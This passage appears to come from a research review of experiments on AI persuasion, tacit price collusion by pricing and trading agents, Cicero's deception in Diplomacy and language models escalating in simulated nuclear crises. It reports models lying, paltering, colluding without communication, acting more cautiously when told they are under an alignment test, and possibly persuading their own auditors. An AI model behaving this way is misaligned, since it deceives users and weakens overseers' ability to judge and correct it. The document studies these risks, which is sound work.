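Models become more persuasive as they get larger, but only slowly. The leading models of the time moved people's views by 10.6 points, and if the trend holds, a model trained with a hundred times as much computation would move them by 13.8. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A small open model did at least as well as the older version when a second model chose its replies. A few large companies may therefore find it hard to keep persuasive AI to themselves, which somewhat eases the worry about a single dominant persuader but not the worry about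 a large number of them.

Personal data about the listener made messages only slightly more persuasive, despite how much people worry about targeted political messages. These models were also less persuasive when they told stories or appealed to the listener's moral values than when they gave facts.

Many of the claims were inaccurate, however. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent accurate, but the most persuasive settings did worse. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of all the features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they had initially disagreed, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

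The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company that trained a chatbot only to be convincing might therefore spread misinformation without meaning to, and would have little commercial reason to notice.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than the choice of a president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each volunteer talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates, and rated their preference on a scale from one candidate to the other.

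After the conversations, the two groups of American volunteers were 2.9 points apart. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the effects in the *Science* study. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its group by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts and evidence cut the gap to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

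Even the American effect is large compared with that of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, realistically put at less than one percentage point on vote choice. They also point out that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models, although all were instructed to stay factual. According to Nature Asia (2025), the volunteers knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects didn't depend on hiding that aim.

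About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later. If everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old opinion, the figure would be about a quarter. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect lasted a month.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who talked to the chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up almost 23 points apart from those who talked to the one arguing against. That group had only 193 people, but the result makes sense, since most Americans had heard a lot about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and probably little about psychedelics. If people are easiest to persuade about things they know little about, that is a problem for anyone who has to oversee a system whose work they barely understand.

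### Chatbots against champion debaters

None of this shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) compared the two directly. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine. In three of its four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues.

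| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from 1,154 contestants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus that depended on how close they came to the AI. Averages could hide a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. Nobody beat the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The best human, a coached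 debater, reached 9.9. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human.

For the coaching trial, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims. Their deficit against the AI systems in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

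The canvassers had a better chance in the last experiment because it tested them at their own job. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and 18 of its canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, making the AI more than three times as effective.

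*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations have sizeable effects on political behaviour, but that conversations packed with information, which are very good at changing attitudes, do less to make people act. In the donation trial, Claude therefore had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve.

A donation of 21 pence to a children's charity hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since many donors were presumably happy to give. But it is now hard to defend the broader claim that people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

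When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Donations were back to normal after about four and a half months. A lasting change of 1.9 points is still impressive for one conversation of about 15 minutes, but an AI would have to keep talking to people to maintain public support.

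### What speed contributed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers slowed some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace and had them write messages of about the same length. The measured lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

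This suggests that the AI's advantage came from getting through more material rather than from a special gift for rhetoric or for reading people. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups of humans and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and once the researchers adjusted for it, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. The restricted AI's ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned, and only about half as much for how well people felt understood.

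Part of the speed gap came from the experiment's rules. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the rules barred everyone from copying and pasting, and barred the human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its staff a library of prepared replies or let them use AI. Even so, an AI that only matches coached champions at their own pace is still remarkable, because it can hold a million such conversations at once.

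Could the advantage keep growing as AI gets faster? Probably not by much within a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 points, which makes roughly 2.6 points per doubling. Another 10 points would then take almost four more doublings, or about 540 claims. At the AI's usual rate of one claim per 50 words or so, that is 28,000 words, and most people would need about two hours to read them. The AI already writes faster than anyone can read, so the listener is now the bottleneck. (The *Science* study estimated a gain of 0.3 points per extra claim, but that can't continue for long either. Five hundred extra claims would move people by 150 points on a 100-point scale.)

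A better system might choose its claims more carefully instead of making more of them. The experiments can't rule this out, because they don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In the second case, an AI that knew the person well enough could go straight to that argument. Personal data helped very little in the *Science* study, which suggests that the models of 2025 couldn't do this.

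In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report results that fit the volume explanation less well. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans, using two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The newest Claude model they tested raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 raised it by about 15 points, and Grok 4 raised it the least, by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but the order was the same on both issues.

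Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations were most persuasive when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, possibly because it did so when people already seemed convinced. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims, so the two sets of results may not conflict, but the amount of information is unlikely to fully explain every model's persuasiveness.

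All seven models did better than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, for example, the chatbots in the first experiment gained 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words, so some of the difference comes from longer exposure.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

If true claims were much more convincing than false ones, persuasive AI might do more good than harm, and a dishonest system would be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

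In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments made the model much less persuasive when promoting the theories. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory while setting out the facts. It could still mislead people somewhat without lying, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. This is called *paltering*, and it is hard to catch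 because a fact-checker who examines each sentence will find nothing wrong.

The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory shifted the beliefs of 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. After a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People were also cautious about what they would say in public. After they heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, the share rose by 9 points at most, which could be chance.

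These protections depend on somebody who knows the truth and can reach the audience. The people being persuaded mostly couldn't tell when they were being misled. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Rost feared that overseers wouldn't be able to tell which of a superintelligence's explanations were sound and which were merely convincing. Ordinary volunteers already struggle to do this with present systems, even on subjects that people understand quite well. Professional overseers would have more time, since they could spend a week checking what the volunteers had to judge in a few minutes.

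A model's effect on beliefs also depends heavily on its developer. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a model that resists this kind of misuse. Presumably they can also build one that doesn't, and its users might not notice the difference.

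### How persuasive AI could become

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could become far more persuasive than any human without manipulating anyone. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. A system that was better than people at finding such actions would be more persuasive even if it never lied, and any skill at manipulation would make it more persuasive still.

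Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal authority. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, and many had seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. They got committees they preferred, and they became grateful to him and somewhat afraid of losing future favours. He became immensely powerful even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

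An AI could search for deals among far more people than a human fixer could. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 people and about 500 billion among a million. Each deal might leave everyone involved better off, even if they would all prefer the AI not to become so powerful. Anyone who refused a deal would lose its benefits and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting theirs. Competing AI systems might offer better terms and take a smaller share, but Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because the system with the most information would find the best deals and gain still more information from them.

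Sceptics argue that people are rarely fooled. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much. He thinks people are quite good at working out whom to trust and, if anything, too hard to influence. Bocconi University describes research suggesting that AI may be close to the limit of how persuasive a single political message can be. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects people to trust language models less if the models keep making things up.

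Others doubt that this resistance will work against AI. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests that chatbots may bypass people's usual vigilance about what others tell them, though this is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research hasn't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

The experiments partly support the sceptics. People responded to what looked like evidence, personal targeting had little effect, and most of the change in their views wore off. But people were poor at recognising false evidence, and their resistance to persuasion would have to rely on that ability.

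Mercier's view is also a weak reply to Binder. People who are good at recognising their own interests would be more likely to accept a good deal, so an honest deal-maker would do better with them than with people who distrust everything. No experiment here tests Binder's argument, because the chatbots could offer only words. His argument also depends on people telling the AI what they want and keeping their side of the bargain. Johnson's colleagues had to keep theirs because they would need him again, and people would have to come to need an AI in the same way. It seems likely that there is a limit to how far one conversation can change a stranger's mind, perhaps not very far above what AI can do already, but it wouldn't constrain an AI that could arrange jobs, loans and votes.

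### Beyond paid volunteers and text

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most did it for money. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear AI lead in 45 of 49 groups defined by age, politics and other characteristics, but none of those groups included people who would never sign up for such a conversation. Outside a survey, people can close the window, watch something else or hear the other side. In an eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had only about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

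Text also suits a machine that can write 294 words in a second. Nobody can follow speech that fast, so in a spoken conversation an AI would lose much of the advantage found in the speed trial, though it might gain others, such as a pleasant voice that never tires. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, doctors or colleagues. Experienced negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters.

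The experiments provide the least evidence about the people whose judgement matters most for accountability. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with misaligned aims might try to persuade the people who audit it. An auditor would know more about the subject than a volunteer and have a professional duty to be suspicious. But an auditor might also work with the same system every day for months, rely on it for much of their analysis, and have no second source for some of what it reported.

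## Experiments on pricing, trading and crisis decisions

Programs that set prices or trade shares act directly, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which had an effect only if a person acted on what they wrote. Researchers have let such programs run firms in laboratory markets, and have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. The market experiments bear mainly on the gradual version of the worry, because the programs have no aim beyond profit and some are very simple. The crisis experiments concern strategy, on which Bostrom's takeover scenario relies heavily.

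### How prices can stay high without an agreement

In a simple example, two shops sell similar coffee machines and set new prices every morning. At the *competitive price*, where neither shop could earn more by changing its own price alone, each makes a profit of 10 a day. If both charge the price that a single owner of both shops would choose, each makes 20. But if only one shop then cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and makes 30 that day.

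If the shops competed for only one day, each would have good reason to undercut the other. Over many days, a shop that is undercut can respond, for example by charging the competitive price for two days and then raising its price again. The shop that cut its price first would gain 10 on the first day and lose 10 on each of the next two, leaving it 10 worse off. A shop that has learned this will not cut its price, even if the two shops never communicate.

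The threat works only on sellers who care enough about the future. Suppose a profit tomorrow is worth δ times the same profit today, and the other shop responds to any cut by charging the competitive price forever. Keeping the price high is then worth 20/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 30 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is worth more if δ is above one half. Shops that change their prices daily easily meet this condition, since few owners would give up half of tomorrow's profit to get the other half today.

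Economists measure how close sellers' profits are to the monopoly level with a *profit-gain index*, which is the observed profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the competitive profit. If the two shops make 18 each, the index is (18 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.8. The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. It can fall below zero, for example when prices are so high that many customers stop buying.

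*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished the cut by temporarily lowering theirs, and prices then gradually rose again. This is *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any human agreement.

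Slow learning can delay competition as well as collusion, so the usual objection that such programs learn too slowly to matter is only partly reassuring. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning programs in pairs, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, which included each program against a copy of itself, 25 ended close to the competitive price. But where neither program used its rival's prices to learn, the market typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

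### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each copy saw all recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes to use in the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

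Prices rose well above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions stressed profit, the sellers earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that a seller with a lower price usually sells more, prices and profits were lower but still above the competitive level.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit, and found the effect again. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That gives an index of about 0.43, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Customers paid 22 per cent more than the competitive price.

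To find out why GPT-4 kept its prices up, the researchers rewound the original runs and replaced the model's notes with a single sentence. GPT-4 set higher prices when the sentence was about avoiding price wars and lower prices when it was about undercutting. Each change was only about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, but it shows that reasoning about retaliation was part of the cause. The models didn't simply follow the textbook calculation, though. Telling them to prefer early profits to late ones should have weakened the threat of punishment, but the average price hardly moved (1.685 instead of 1.689).

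The information a model receives seems to matter at least as much as its instructions. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they received a full record of past prices, including the rival's. Models that received only a summary of their own results, and chose new prices about every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. In one run, a model with the full record faced a crude rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. The model began matching the rule's price in round 3. Because equal prices split the customers, the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

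### Different sellers in one market

Most of these experiments used identical or very similar sellers, but real competitors may buy their software from different companies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
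| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. With five sellers, customers did almost as well as under full competition.

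A market with several companies' models isn't necessarily safe either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. The profit-gain index was 0.79 when all four sellers ran on Claude, 0.72 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. The GPT sellers gained nothing, but only because they raised prices past the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than single-model markets, and the only mix that was significantly more competitive had one seller running on each model.

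Gemini raised prices in the mixed markets by starting with a high price and keeping it. Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and took more of the profit, while GPT took the least. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price after only about one in five new undercuts, so high prices depended less on punishment here than they did between the two coffee-machine shops. The models came from different developers and exchanged no messages, yet they still kept prices high, which is also a problem for proposals to have AI systems from different developers check one another.

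In these artificial markets, costs never change, no newcomer can enter, and buyers can't haggle or wait for a sale. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that a few extra sellers could undo much of the effect. But some real markets, such as petrol in a small town, have only two or three sellers. Only data from real markets can show how often the laboratory result occurs in them.

### Traders that hold back

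Collusion works differently in financial markets. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but buying pushes the price up and reveals the information to everyone else. Several speculators with the same information would make the most money as a group if they all bought slowly. But each could gain by buying faster than the rest, just as a seller can gain by undercutting its rivals.

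Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with Q-learning traders. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". Dou and colleagues found that one of the two ways this happened was through the programs' response to price changes, where random trading was low and many investors paid little attention to information about the share's value. The programs treated an unusual price move as a sign that somebody had traded too much. They then traded aggressively as well, which removed that trader's gain.

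In other conditions the programs held back because they had learned badly. A program might try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck, and never try it again. If it had been lucky, it would have repeated the trade, and later results would have corrected its overestimate. Programs with this bias all become too cautious, which keeps everybody's profits up. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues attribute the overall harm to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity" and warn that prices may reveal less about what shares are worth and that trading may become harder.

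Better learning should reduce collusion that comes from mistakes, because a more capable trading system would find the profit it was missing. It might also strengthen collusion that relies on recognising and punishing a rival's moves. The simulations used simple learning algorithms, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

### When changing sellers doesn't help

Market accountability depends on customers being able to go elsewhere. When algorithms collude on price, a customer who leaves one seller finds much the same price at others. Sellers can also divide the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two language models each chose how much of two products to sell, and they split the market without being able to communicate. A buyer then has only one seller for each product, even though both firms are still in business.

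Democratic accountability is supposed to take over when competition fails, but Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. An investigator looking for meetings and messages would find none. The managers may not know what their software has learned, and asking it may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it wouldn't, but the same family of models did so in their experiment. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

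It may also be unclear whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that pushed prices up earned less than the two that closely followed it. If the aim was to take back the profit, a penalty for leading the increase would fall on the wrong firm.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the description of this behaviour as collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" partly because of its legal meaning. Brown has a point about blame, but a customer who pays 22 per cent too much loses the same money whether or not anyone intended it.

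Regulators wouldn't need to prove intent if they could change the conditions that keep prices high. They could restrict the data that competing programs share, or block mergers that would leave only two or three sellers. Auditors would have to examine the information each program receives as well as its instructions. These measures seem feasible with present systems, which people can run thousands of times in a test market. The experiments are still a warning about gradual displacement, because cheap models with no hidden aims and no great advantage over people were enough to weaken both kinds of accountability.

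### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Pricing requires choosing only one number at a time, whereas the board game Diplomacy requires negotiation. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and promise one another support, then all reveal their moves at once, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, an AI system that played the game at a human level. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero as a fairly small language model combined with a separate planning program, and notes that it needed extensive training on games between people. The paper also provides a setup that lets any language model play the full game.

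*AI Deception* (2023) documents one case in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, and another in which it attacked a player it had agreed not to fight. After a technical fault kept it offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

Still, Cicero probably won more through strategy than through lying. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, which took the human players more than 200 hours in total. Cicero consistently outplayed them, mostly through better moves on the board, but it was weak at deception and persuasion. Its strategic skill also depended on conditions that a foreign minister doesn't have: a small map, fixed rules and many past games to learn from.

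### Language models in nuclear crises

An early study tested five language models in a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the most detailed recent study and uses newer models and longer games. In its 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a government's survival. Each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

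| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever used any of the eight concessions available to them. They also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time while the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had said it would once the crisis turned nuclear.

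GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Its opponent had expected more restraint, as would anyone judging by its record.

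The table overstates how readily the models chose nuclear war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that the game included random accidents, which could only make an action more violent. They occurred 46 times and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, out of three in total. It also notes that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 per cent of its actions. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 11 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 85 per cent of games (1 − 0.89¹⁶). So the high rates partly reflect how many chances the models had.

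The figures are much lower for single decisions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons more than 1.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

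*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in the same position, which neither of these two studies did, though it used older models. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and the models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but they were also more inclined to hold fire until fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor at simulating how different people would react.

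### Whether a game says anything about a war

A model may treat a simulation as a game to win, since nobody dies in it. Payne's scoring rewarded territory, so a player who made concessions would mostly lose. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games reveal something about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They also suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons. Officials are more doubtful in private, but those discussions rarely reach the training data.

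This is a good reason not to use the results to predict a war between human governments. It matters less for predicting what an AI adviser would recommend, because that requires information about language models. However, a model might give different advice if it treated the crisis as real.

A small change to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, in the role of a country's leader, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered every model's score and reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties were the most important for 12 afterward.

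Real governments wouldn't add that sentence, so an inspector who announced a safety test might get more cautious advice than generals would. The models might also have recognised the plain version as a test, in which case neither score reliably predicts what they would advise in a real crisis. The experiment shows that the answers depend on the setting, but not in which direction they would change in a real crisis.

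In practice, the models are more likely to advise than to command. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such systems already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

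A president might therefore make the final choice from a list of options that a model had drafted, and a parliamentary inquiry could later ask why peace talks weren't on it. Officials could give the inquiry the exact question they had put to the model, but the model might well recommend something else if they asked it again.

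## Persuasion and pricing algorithms in real use

The persuasion and pricing experiments took place under artificial conditions. In ordinary use so far, persuasion has lost most of its effect, while pricing software seems to have kept much more of its effect.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also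 used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret instructions applied only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation and only if the subject fit. A supporter of basic income who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might have got ordinary advice, plus a remark about what such payments would cost.

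The secret arguments changed the share of people supporting a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the secret arguments had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

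Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. By the end, 40 per cent of the group still hadn't seen a mention.

The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. The biased version raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 per person reached, a fifth of the 0.36 for open persuasion. Covert persuasion therefore had about half the effect because fewer people saw an argument, and about a fifth of that because the effect on those who did was smaller. The sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words per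 conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

The researchers measured suspicion with ratings, so they can't say what share of users noticed the bias. On a five-point scale, users of the biased version agreed 0.13 points more strongly that it was trying to persuade them. The average would rise by the same amount if 13 in 100 users moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. Users of the biased version were also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, although they didn't send significantly fewer messages. The researchers paid all users $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay. A company that tried this might lose some customers, but the measured effects were small.

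An earlier pilot on the same service was less reassuring. It found that hidden persuasion worked moderately well once people had a reason to talk about the subject. The researchers secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, then paid people to discuss social media with it. The biased version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on attitudes to basic income. More than half of that effect remained after three weeks, but it had largely gone after nine.

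Voters seldom bring up politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 mentioned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. But a legislator's assistant who asks an AI system to summarise a bill on AI regulation has already brought up politics.

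The trial may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were deliberately gentle and the researchers didn't retrain the models to be more persuasive. But the topic favoured covert persuasion, since most Americans have no firm opinion of basic income. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could send many chatbots the same questions and look for a change in the answers. This should work well against a bias that affects every user, but much less well against one aimed at a dozen people, because an auditor would have to know whose account to imitate.

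### The 2026 midterm elections

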